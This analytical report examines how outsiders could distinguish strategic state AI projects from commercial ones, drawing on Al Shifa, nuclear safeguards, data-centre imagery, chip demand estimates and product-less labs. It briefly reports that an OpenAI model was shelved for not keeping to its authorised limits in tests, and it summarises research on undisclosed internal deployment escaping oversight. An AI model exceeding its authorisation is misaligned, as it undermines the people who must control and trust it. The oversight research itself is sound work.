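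Kroll's client had an interest in the firm's findings, which is a reason to treat them with care. But Marshall reports that the firm set its own terms and worked independently, and many of its staff were former American and British officials. The Independent's *Factory bombed by US was not terror plant*, based on part of the Kroll report, says Kroll judged the American information to be incorrect, out of date or based on false inferences.

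### The soil sample

The strongest evidence in the American case was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. The CIA believed that EMPTA had no commercial use, so a genuine find would have been much better evidence than guards or missing products. Critics suggested that the chemical could have come from pesticide production.

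Idris commissioned European laboratories to test new samples from the ruins. Rouhi (1999) reports in *Analytical credibility* that they found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, EMPA. When the chemists added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, they could recover less than 2 per cent of it after five days, so failing to find it weeks after the strike means little. The absence of EMPA is harder to reconcile with the American claim, because EMPA probably lasts for years. The rapid loss of EMPTA in these trials also raises a question about the original result. The American sample reportedly waited a month for analysis, by which time most of the EMPTA should have decayed, unless there was a great deal of it or storage conditions slowed the decay.

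These tests do not prove that the American laboratory made a mistake. The new samples came from a bombed site, and Washington released too little about its own sample for outsiders to compare the two. According to Human Rights Watch, Washington also refused an independent analysis and rejected a Security Council investigation. Benjamin and Simon reply that publicity had already endangered the agent, and that nobody can secretly collect soil in a hostile country to the standards of a criminal court. This is a reasonable defence of the agent, but a sample without an independent check is still weaker evidence, whatever the reason.

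Benjamin and Simon also cite links between the factory and Iraqi weapons scientists, which they say UN inspectors independently confirmed. They add the testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, at the embassy bombing trial in 2001. Al-Fadl said that in 1993 or early 1994 he visited a building in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum, where others told him that al-Qaeda was helping the Sudanese government make chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon acknowledge that his testimony raises the possibility that the missiles hit the wrong target, but they think it most plausible that both sites were involved.

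Al-Fadl's testimony makes it more likely that Sudan had a weapons programme, but it was second-hand, concerned a different building and described events more than four years before the strike. The link to Al Shifa depends mainly on the soil evidence. In September, the Acronym Institute (1998) noted a New York Times report that senior State Department and CIA officials had considered the evidence insufficient to justify destroying the factory.

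Michael Barletta, of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, reviewed the public evidence in *Chemical Weapons in the Sudan*. The Sudanese government circulated the full text at the Security Council as an attachment to its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). Barletta accepted that a small quantity of the chemical might at some point have been in or near the Al Shifa factory, but he judged that the factory had probably played no part in developing chemical weapons, which still seems the best reading of the evidence.

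The Al Shifa plant had customers and probably had no military guards. Observers had reported signs that were not there, so interpreting the signs more skillfully would not have corrected the error. In an ordinary false alarm, by contrast, a harmless plant does happen to have guards and no customers.

### How nuclear inspectors grade signs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a formal method for ranking signs. In the 1990s, its experts drew up the Physical Model, a technical map of the known routes from uranium ore to bomb material. For each process on the map, they listed the equipment, materials, waste and other traces that might reveal it, and graded each as a strong, medium or weak indicator.

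An indicator's grade depends on how specific it is to the process. An observer would almost never see a strong indicator unless the process existed or was under development. A weak indicator can appear for many other reasons, and a medium one falls in between. For example, a large electricity supply would be weak evidence of a uranium enrichment plant, because aluminium smelters also need a lot of power.

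This is close to requiring a low false-alarm rate, and it gives little information about the hit rate. A secret plant may not show a particular strong indicator, so failing to find one is not necessarily reassuring. The grades also refer to a process, whereas an analyst may want to know its purpose. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations uses the same basic technology as one that enriches it for bombs. Even a perfect indicator of enrichment would not settle the question of intent, unless inspectors could also see how far the enrichment had gone or why the owners had hidden it.

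### The safeguards record

The IAEA's inspections and accounts of nuclear material, known as safeguards, have a mixed record on undeclared work.

| Case | How the undeclared work came to light | What the inspectors contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors much wider powers, and a defector and foreign intelligence services helped them | Before the war, they had regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha without discovering secret work on the same site |
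| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium | They found the discrepancy themselves |
| Iran (Natanz), 2002 | An exiled opposition group named the site in public | They confirmed the plant and investigated its history |
| Libya, 2003 | Libya admitted its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States | They verified the admission |
| Syria (Dair Alzour), 2007 | Israel bombed the building | They found uranium particles in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that it had very likely been a reactor |
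| Iran (Fordow), 2009 | Western intelligence services found the site, and Iran disclosed it days before they made it public | They inspected it after the disclosure |

North Korea was the only case in which the agency's own measurements provided the first solid evidence, and inspectors were already at the declared site there. In the other cases, the agency mostly confirmed or added detail to what someone else had revealed. The Office of Technology Assessment had described this weakness in 1993. Its analysts had high confidence that states were not diverting significant quantities of material from inspected reactors, and thought that secret production and black-market purchases were the greater danger.

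After the Iraq case, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The later cases do not test it fairly, because Libya and Syria had no such agreement in force when their secret work became known, and Iran was not applying one in 2002 or 2009.

Once the inspectors knew where to look, physical traces could be very strong evidence. Iran had tested enrichment machines at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that it had presented as a watch factory. It delayed IAEA sampling there in 2003 and extensively renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors wiped the surfaces, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

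### From factories to data centres

These cases cannot be used to estimate hit rates or false-alarm rates for AI projects, or even for chemical plants. They are well known because of confessions, invasions, defections or bombings, so the sample leaves out secret plants that nobody discovered and the many ordinary factories that analysts briefly suspected and then dropped. Nobody has counted how many harmless factories in countries under threat of attack have air defences nearby, so we cannot judge how strongly the missiles at Rabta pointed to a weapons plant.

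The most important difference is that AI may have no equivalent of EMPTA or a particle of enriched uranium. Chips keep no lasting trace of the work they have done. The closest counterparts are the training data and the finished model, either of which might be specialised enough to reveal a military purpose. But outsiders would usually need access to the project's computers to examine them, and the owners could delete them far more easily than Iran could clean a workshop. If such a trace were found, then judging by Al Shifa, other governments would want to know who collected it and whether anyone else could check it.

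Reports about products and guards need the same care. The CIA already knew that Al Shifa sold medicines, and Sudanese pharmacists could have confirmed it. An analyst who writes that an AI project has no products should also record how thoroughly anyone has looked for them, because it is easy to overlook customers and conclude that there are none.

Supplier records may transfer better to AI projects. Advanced AI chips, like Iraq's growth medium, come from a few companies, which keep sales records that the buyer cannot alter. UNSCOM could also compare Iraq's purchases with the amount its hospitals were known to use. To argue that a data centre has too many chips for its market, an analyst needs a similar figure for commercial demand, which is much harder to estimate in a young industry whose customers keep finding new uses for computing time.

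## Imagery, power and chip evidence on computing beyond market demand

Outsiders have become fairly good at estimating how much computing a data centre can do, but they are much less sure how much of it paying customers would want.

### From cooling fans to chips

The most detailed public method comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

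Cooling is the most useful of these, because chips turn their electricity into heat that the owner has to remove. The researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to get a capacity per unit. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A second division gives the number of chips:

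Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The equipment overhead, typically a factor of 1.74, covers the other processors, memory and networking around each chip. At that value, a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would hold about 57,000 chips. The researchers can rarely see which chips a site uses, so they usually infer the type from what the owner had recently bought. To compare sites, they convert each site's chips into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

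Permits can be used to check estimates made from imagery. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include their number and power, the owner's name and blueprints. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on the seven cooling towers gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Backup generators often match a site's full load, but at the largest sites they increasingly fall short of it, so their permits can lead to underestimates of a site's power use.

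The cooling estimate could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because equipment of the same size can run harder or more gently. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data. They estimate that 80 per cent of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW example, this means between about 41,000 and 80,000 chips, provided the guess about chip type is right. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

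Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers judged that a building was operating when they saw water vapour above its cooling towers, or the coloured blurs that moving fans leave in a satellite image. They put the campus at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips by August 2026. That is 18 per cent of the IT power of Colossus 2, the American site with the most computing capacity, but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips compute less per unit of electricity. An analyst who knew only the power supply and assumed American chips would have overestimated Horinger's capacity by a factor of about two and a half, and might have wrongly concluded that it exceeded market demand.

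The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with their owners' announcements. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the builder reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, the cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs showed 35. The study's author had worked on the institute's database, so this is not an independent test of the cooling method.

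Images show a site's construction better than its use. Photographs of the foundations may show where the racks will stand, but the roof later hides the chips. The Federation of American Scientists found that parked vehicles may be among the few visible signs of activity after a site opens, and they show only that staff have come to work.

### What the databases leave out

Epoch AI's database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that this was 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. A year earlier, the figure was about 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and it omits many smaller ones, so a foreign project's absence is weak evidence that the project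 does not exist.

Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's size may not show who uses it, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret. Ownership outside the United States is also obscure. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. They could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 36 per cent of the investment. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value.

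Those figures are about who operates the sites, and an American operator's main customer could still be a foreign ministry. But they limit the test for excess capacity, because an analyst who does not know who operates a site can hardly compare its capacity with the operator's sales.

### Estimating demand

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a rare public estimate of how many AI chips a country's customers need. The newsletter's analyst added up the computing that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance would require, and got about 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because traffic drops at night and operators keep some in reserve for peaks. If they are busy 55 per cent of the time, China would need about 431,000.

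Training needs a separate calculation because it comes in bursts. The analyst estimated that Chinese developers use 298 million chip-hours a year for training and experiments. If each training chip is available for four months a year and busy for 80 per cent of that time, it provides about 2,336 hours, so the country needs another 128,000 chips, bringing the minimum to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are active at any moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or waiting for the next training run. Dividing by 0.2 gives a total of 2.8 million chips.

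His starting figures for individual users are questionable too. He assumed 300 million casual users each generate about 1,000 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and need about 1,000 chips in total. For businesses, he assumed one chip handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the casual users would need about 15,600 chips. Smaller models that need less computing might explain the difference, but an outsider seldom knows which model a company's users are getting.

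The table changes one assumption at a time. The first five results use ChinaTalk's own ranges. The sixth is a hypothetical case, and the last corrects what looks like double counting.

| Assumption changed | Implied number of chips in China (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 2.8 million |
| Business use at the low or high end of its range | 2.5 to 3.0 million |
| Serving chips busy 70 or 40 per cent of the time | 2.3 to 3.6 million |
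| 30 per cent of all chips active | 1.9 million |
| 10 per cent of all chips active | 5.6 million |
| Training and research use as much computing as serving | 6.6 million |
| Idle time counted only once | 1.4 million |

The analyst counted idle time twice, because his figure of 558,000 already allowed for it. If 20 per cent of all chips are active at a given moment, he should divide only the active chips by 0.2. These are the 237,000 serving users and an average of about 34,000 in training, so the total would be 1.4 million, half his published estimate.

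Another analyst at the newsletter had independently counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to foreign clouds, and found about 2.7 million chips. The match between the two results depends heavily on the assumption that 20 per cent of chips are active. Without this assumption, the known workloads account for only about 558,000 chips. The other two million or so might be in warehouses, half-finished halls or a secret programme. The calculation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it cannot reveal an excess of chips over demand because it fills the gap by assuming that chips are idle.

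Military use is small compared with these errors. The analyst allowed 45,000 chips for government surveillance, military-adjacent work and industrial systems together, and said he was least confident in this figure. Lowering the share of active chips from 20% to 19% adds nearly 150,000 chips to the total.

### Revenue and capital spending

For a single project, revenue may be easier to find than the number of users. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one GW of IT power at $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. If the servers last five years and the rest lasts fifteen, the owner must recover about $6 billion a year before paying for electricity, staff or interest. A company with one GW that earned $3 billion a year from AI would seem to have built twice what its market could support.

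Assuming instead that the servers last three years raises the annual cost to about $9.5 billion and the apparent excess to more than threefold. But growth could remove that excess. If the company's revenue doubles every year, it will reach $12 billion in two years, roughly the time it takes to build a large site. These revenues and lifetimes are invented, but fast growth is realistic. ChinaTalk cites fivefold annual growth in the number of tokens AI users consume worldwide. A company that expected its own traffic to grow that fast over those two years would have reason to build for 25 times its present traffic, unless it also expected to need fewer chips per token.

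Research makes the comparison even harder. A laboratory may use a large share of its chips for experiments and for training unreleased models, which bring in no revenue yet. In the table, raising training and research to the level of serving more than doubles the chips that an entirely commercial industry would need. An analyst who compares chips only with current customer demand will count all the chips used for this research as excess.

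The large American companies would fail a test that simply compared their spending with their income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records a June 2026 projection by the institute's researchers that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By June, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks had doubled as a share of the American economy, to 1.4 per cent. These companies have some military customers, but their income comes overwhelmingly from businesses and consumers. They are spending ahead of demand because each fears being short of capacity if demand arrives.

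Chinese companies are doing the same on a smaller scale. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* reports that the capital spending of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose from about $35 billion in 2024 to more than $50 billion in 2025, and may reach about $100 billion in 2026. Bad investments are common during a boom, and some of this spending may turn out to be a mistake. A bad commercial investment looks the same as a strategic reserve in overhead imagery.

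### Idle data centres in China

Western China has more data centre capacity than the market demands, mostly for mundane reasons. In February 2022, the Chinese government launched Eastern Data Western Compute, a programme to process data from the crowded east in western regions, where land and electricity are cheap. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites a Beijing industry association's finding that clients used only 34 to 41 per cent of the racks in three of the programme's clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. An earlier national plan had aimed for 60 per cent.

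Local officials had built data centres to collect subsidies, and struggling property investors had put their money into the centres. Customers in the east found that the network connection could account for 75 per cent of the cost of some tasks. Other tasks would not run because the western machines had the wrong chips or software. Many sites ended up storing data instead of processing it. Zhongwei has since changed its incentives so that builders are rewarded only after they have found clients and installed the equipment.

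Planners had also misjudged the economics of building data centres far from customers to get cheap power. Officials justified the programme partly by saying that electricity could make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. But Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, cite an estimate that electricity is about 5 per cent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW facility once construction and chips are included.

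Some of the surplus was deliberate. The central government has endorsed building "moderately ahead of current demand", according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, and some provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large facilities that use Chinese chips.

This policy has a geopolitical aim as well as commercial ones, since the government wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The government could also call on idle capacity in a crisis. But an analyst can infer little about any one site from a national aim. A half-empty hall in Gansu may exist because a local official wanted a subsidy, and treating it as a military reserve would repeat the error in Arnold's story of the stockpiled chips.

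Reports that Chinese data centres are empty also need care. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, dismiss this belief as a lazy assumption. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and found that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15. They are promoting their own data product, so they have a reason to criticise the alternatives, but a spread that wide would make it impossible to calculate how far national capacity exceeds demand.

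Part of the disagreement arises because China has too much of one kind of computing and too little of another. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes shortages of advanced capacity alongside underused older and weaker machines. An executive made the same point at a November conference, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. UDN reports Goldman Sachs's finding that customers were slow to fill new halls partly because they could not get enough chips. Halls that lack chips are surplus floor space rather than surplus computing.

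### The claim of "dark compute"

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports that China's industry ministry announced the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. This was more than 6,000 times the Chinese total in the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. The comparison was behind headlines in April 2026 that suggested China had a vast undisclosed store of computing.

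The government itself had published the large figure, so it was not a secret. The ministry counted the simple, low-precision calculations that AI uses, while the Top500 tests more demanding ones. The Star puts the ministry's figure at roughly 120 to 230 exaflops after conversion to the ranking's standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the ranking lists individual supercomputers, and many commercial data centres never enter it.

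The ministry's total of 1,882 exaflops is unsurprising. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives an official total of 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If officials count in the 16-bit format common in such statistics, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100 chips, fewer than the 2.7 million in the newsletter's count of supplies. But Tao reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, so either China doubled its capacity in six months or the totals cover different equipment.

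China does conceal some of its most advanced supercomputers. Their owners have stopped submitting them to the Top500, and insideHPC (2025) found that several systems of about one exaflop, which outsiders widely believe to exist, were missing from China's own top 100 list. The usual explanation is that Beijing fears provoking more trade sanctions. Some of these machines may do military work, but the same fear would be a reason to hide civilian ones, such as a weather-forecasting computer. Neither the hidden supercomputers nor the ministry's total can show that any AI project is larger than its market requires.

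### Training or serving customers

The same chips can usually train a model and run it for users, and ChinaTalk describes training clusters that switch to serving users between runs. Outsiders might still tell training from serving by a site's electricity use. A training run can keep thousands of chips at full load for weeks, whereas a chatbot's traffic falls when its users sleep, and an analyst could look for that daily rhythm in hourly power readings. Thermal satellites might eventually help, since the sharpest commercial ones now resolve details of about 3.5 metres, although the Federation of American Scientists study leaves this to future research.

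The rhythm would be easy to misread because recommendation systems run around the clock with little drop at night, and a service with users on several continents may do the same. Sites can also divide their chips between both kinds of work. For now, outsiders mostly learn how a company uses its chips from people with inside knowledge. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and had no current plans to train models on them. The report relied on people familiar with the plans. Photographs could not have confirmed it at that point because DeepSeek had not yet installed the chips.

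Even if an analyst could tell training from serving perfectly, heavy training would be poor evidence of strategic intent, because every company that develops large models has to train them. Heavy serving would not prove a commercial aim either, since an intelligence agency that uses a model to sort intercepted messages is also running a finished model. The distinction would be most useful if a site appeared to be serving users on a huge scale but nobody could find those users.

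### Projects that show no excess

A strategic project may also have no visible surplus, because its directors can rent capacity from a commercial provider or share a site with a company that has plenty of customers. A tenant would not stand out in China, where renting is already normal among large technology companies. UDN reports that ByteDance accounts for about a fifth of the country's completed data centre capacity and leases nearly all of it.

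The computing capacity a country uses can also be abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that American rules set no customer limits on remote access to advanced chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies appears to know how much Chinese customers rent. The renters may all be ordinary businesses, but an estimate that covers only chips in China will miss the ones they rent abroad.

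Governments can pool capacity as well. China's national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can assign work to about 110 exaflops of their capacity, for uses including scientific research and government services, according to Global Times. That is about 7 per cent of the official national total at the end of 2025. A ministry with access to such a pool could do a lot of computing without its own building, and how busy each facility looked would still depend on its ordinary customers.

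### Rating

Computing beyond market demand is a weak sign of strategic intent. Its false-alarm rate is high because commercial companies build ahead of demand, do research that earns nothing yet and sometimes misjudge the market. Its hit rate is probably modest, since strategic projects can use rented or shared capacity. If 60 per cent of strategic projects and 40 per cent of commercial ones appeared to have excess computing, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the sign would raise the chance of strategic intent from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. Those percentages are guesses, but an analyst would need far better demand figures to justify a much higher ratio.

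The sign deserves more weight when the chips are scarce. In a shortage, the owner of advanced chips can rent them out at once, so a company that leaves them idle, or uses them for work that it never sells, gives up income. A company gives up no such income by leaving racks empty in a remote province. A moderate rating would be reasonable if supplier records showed that a project held a large stock of scarce chips for years, and the project neither sold nor rented out their use and had no research plans large enough to need them. UNSCOM relied on the same kind of evidence when it challenged Iraq over its imports of growth medium.

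Faking excess computing capacity is expensive, since the buildings and utilities for one GW cost about $12 billion even without servers. Hiding a real excess is easier. It is easy for a state that can use its own companies' data centres, and moderately hard for a project that has to rent abroad or spread its work over many sites, because the project may lose speed and has to trust the operators with its secrets. A project's owners may not need to hide the excess if they can plausibly say that they expect more customers next year.

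## Market evidence on projects without products

A company that spends billions of dollars and sells nothing must be getting its money from someone other than customers. This is only weak evidence that a government, or an investor acting for one, is funding the project to give a state an advantage, because private investors now give AI laboratories billions of dollars years before they expect a sale.

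### Safe Superintelligence

The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in June 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that SSI will release no products until it has built superintelligence. When it raised the $2 billion in 2025, SSI had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles.

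Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and at $32 billion the following year. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, but the companies did not give the amount. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI said the money would let it multiply its computing tenfold within a year. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist put Nvidia's stake at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion. A month after the deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put total funding at $7 billion and reported rumours of a coming model. In mid-November, Newcomer's *The AI 100*, a ranking of private AI companies, still described SSI as a laboratory without public products.

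SSI's investors are better evidence of its purpose than its lack of products. Its named backers include Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Greenoaks Capital, investment firms that have to earn a return for their own clients. A foreign analyst who knew nothing about SSI's owners would see no products, strict secrecy and a fast-growing stock of chips with no customers to use them, which are three of the six signs. The list of investors would not reassure a government that fears superintelligence itself, since SSI openly intends to build it.

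### How many laboratories sell nothing

Investors use the term "neolabs" for companies like SSI. These start-ups are usually founded by well-known researchers and pursue long-term technical breakthroughs before products. The table gives six examples, with details mainly from Singh, Ámbito's *Neolabs* and, for Discovery Loop, Inc. Russia.

| Laboratory | Reported funding | Stated aim | Products in late 2026 |
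|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 to 8 billion | Safe superintelligence | None |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | AI that runs experiments and improves its own algorithms | None, though it has shown early results to possible clients |
| Flapping Airplanes | About $1.2 billion | Models that need less data and computing | None |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | AI that understands the physical world | None |
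| Mirendil | $200 million | Autonomous AI systems | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | AI that extends human will and judgement | Tinker, a service for customising models |

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had released anything. An analyst who flagged it as possibly strategic because it had no product would have had to withdraw the flag once it released Tinker, although the company's owners and aims had not obviously changed.

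Wider counts suggest that these cases are typical. The Economist found 29 neolabs, founded within a two-year period, that had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had not. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* counts more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years, and Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley investor, counts 119 and $94.3 billion since 2024. Most of the 119 have no revenue. The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of a neolab, and investors such as Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, may prefer a broad one.

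If 19 of 29 commercial laboratories have no product, the false-alarm rate is about 66 per cent. Even if every strategic project lacked products, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5. But this comparison is biased, because investors use the word "neolab" for companies that put research first. Adding 71 established AI companies, all with products, would lower the false-alarm rate to 19 per cent. If 60 per cent of strategic projects lacked products, the likelihood ratio would then be about 3.

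A still broader comparison would make the sign look strong, but most of the companies in it are nothing like an AI laboratory. Minval Politika, relaying the Financial Times, reports forecasts that 243 of 6,883 companies with a primary listing in the United States, or 3.5 per cent, will have no revenue in the coming year. With the same hit rate of 60 per cent, the ratio would be 17. Using that ratio would repeat the mistake of comparing the Rabta plant with drug factories in countries that nobody was likely to bomb.

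All the money SSI has reportedly raised would buy about a fifth of a gigawatt of IT power, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. The companies known to run AI at the gigawatt scale have products and large revenues. A project that owned a gigawatt and sold nothing would therefore be far more unusual than SSI.

### Why investors pay before there is a product

Investors could value SSI at $32 billion without thinking it likely to succeed. Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 valued that company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). A chance of about 2 per cent that SSI will one day be worth as much would justify its price, if we ignore the wait and the new shares it would have to issue. If those shares halved the early investors' stake, the chance would need to be about 4 per cent.

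Such a bet resembles buying an option, and Leonis Capital explains why AI laboratories attract it. In most fields of hard science, a company needs years to turn a discovery into a product, but an AI laboratory can go from a breakthrough to paying customers in months, so it loses less by leaving the product until last. Revenue can then grow quickly, as it did at Anthropic, where sales rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

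Long periods of research without revenue are also normal in biotechnology, but outsiders can use clinical trials and regulators' decisions to follow a company's progress. AI laboratories have no equivalent milestones. Leonis Capital found that investors often value them by who founded them, who has agreed to join and how many other investors want to invest. A laboratory can therefore go years without a product or public evidence of progress and still be an ordinary, if risky, business.

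Some laboratories also have safety or secrecy reasons for not releasing products. SSI says it wants to keep safety ahead of capability, and releasing early models would add commercial pressure. Sutskever has told associates that he has found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, and a public model might help rivals work out his approach.

A government could have any of these motives too. A ministry might fund a laboratory for the same small chance of an enormous gain, and would have just as much reason to keep the method secret. So the motives explain why the false-alarm rate is high, but they do not show that any particular laboratory is harmless.

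### Models that companies keep back

Companies with large sales also withhold some of their models. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, so the apparent lack of a product was a delay of a few weeks.

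Releases of models with strong hacking skills are harder to interpret because governments have intervened in them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess what the model could do. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over similar concerns. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in stages, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received it first.

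The directive is good evidence that the government thought the models mattered to national security, but it says little about why Anthropic built them. A foreign intelligence service could read these episodes as a government reserving a cyber weapon for itself, and the public record does not rule out that American agencies used the models while others could not. The evidence against that reading is that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July and that the restrictions hurt Anthropic's business. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) says Anthropic had to block foreign nationals and could do so in time only by switching the models off for everyone.

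A gap between releases may also mean that no hidden model exists. Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). An outsider who saw only that releases had slowed could not have told this delay from a decision to keep a finished model for private use.

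### Use inside the company

A company can use a model without ever releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that leading companies may keep their most capable systems for their own use, especially for AI research, and that outsiders might not notice because most scrutiny begins when a model goes on sale. A company could therefore gain a great deal of power before the public or its own government knew. Stix and colleagues recommended, among other measures, that companies share information about internal use with selected outside bodies.

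Analysts can infer little about a company's other work from a full range of products. The company can keep earning money from older models while using a better one for something outsiders don't know about. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Outsiders learned that the model existed, and roughly how good it was at mathematics, because OpenAI chose to tell them. The manuscripts do not show how much computing the model used or what else it was used for.

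Outsiders may learn more from embedded evaluators, independent experts who assess a company's systems from the inside. Anthropic has committed to the idea, and OpenAI now has evaluators whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". These evaluators focus mainly on safety, but they might notice if a large share of a company's computing went to an undisclosed client. A foreign government would still have to trust people who work inside a rival country's companies.

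### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The public mission of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) sounds far more strategic than SSI's investor list. The city government and two national ministries backed the institute's creation in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). Its sole stated mission is artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches or exceeds human ability at most mental tasks.

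*Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the institute's director, Zhu Songchun, told state bodies the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite". That phrase refers to China's Cold War programmes to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The institute has room for 1,000 staff and works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

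The six signs would mostly have missed it:

- **Computing:** Zhu considers large language models misguided and too expensive, and prefers what the institute calls "small data, big task" research. A search for oversized data centres would probably have passed it by.
- **Products:** CSET describes research and recruitment rather than sales. But most publicly funded research institutes also sell little, so the ratio is close to 1.
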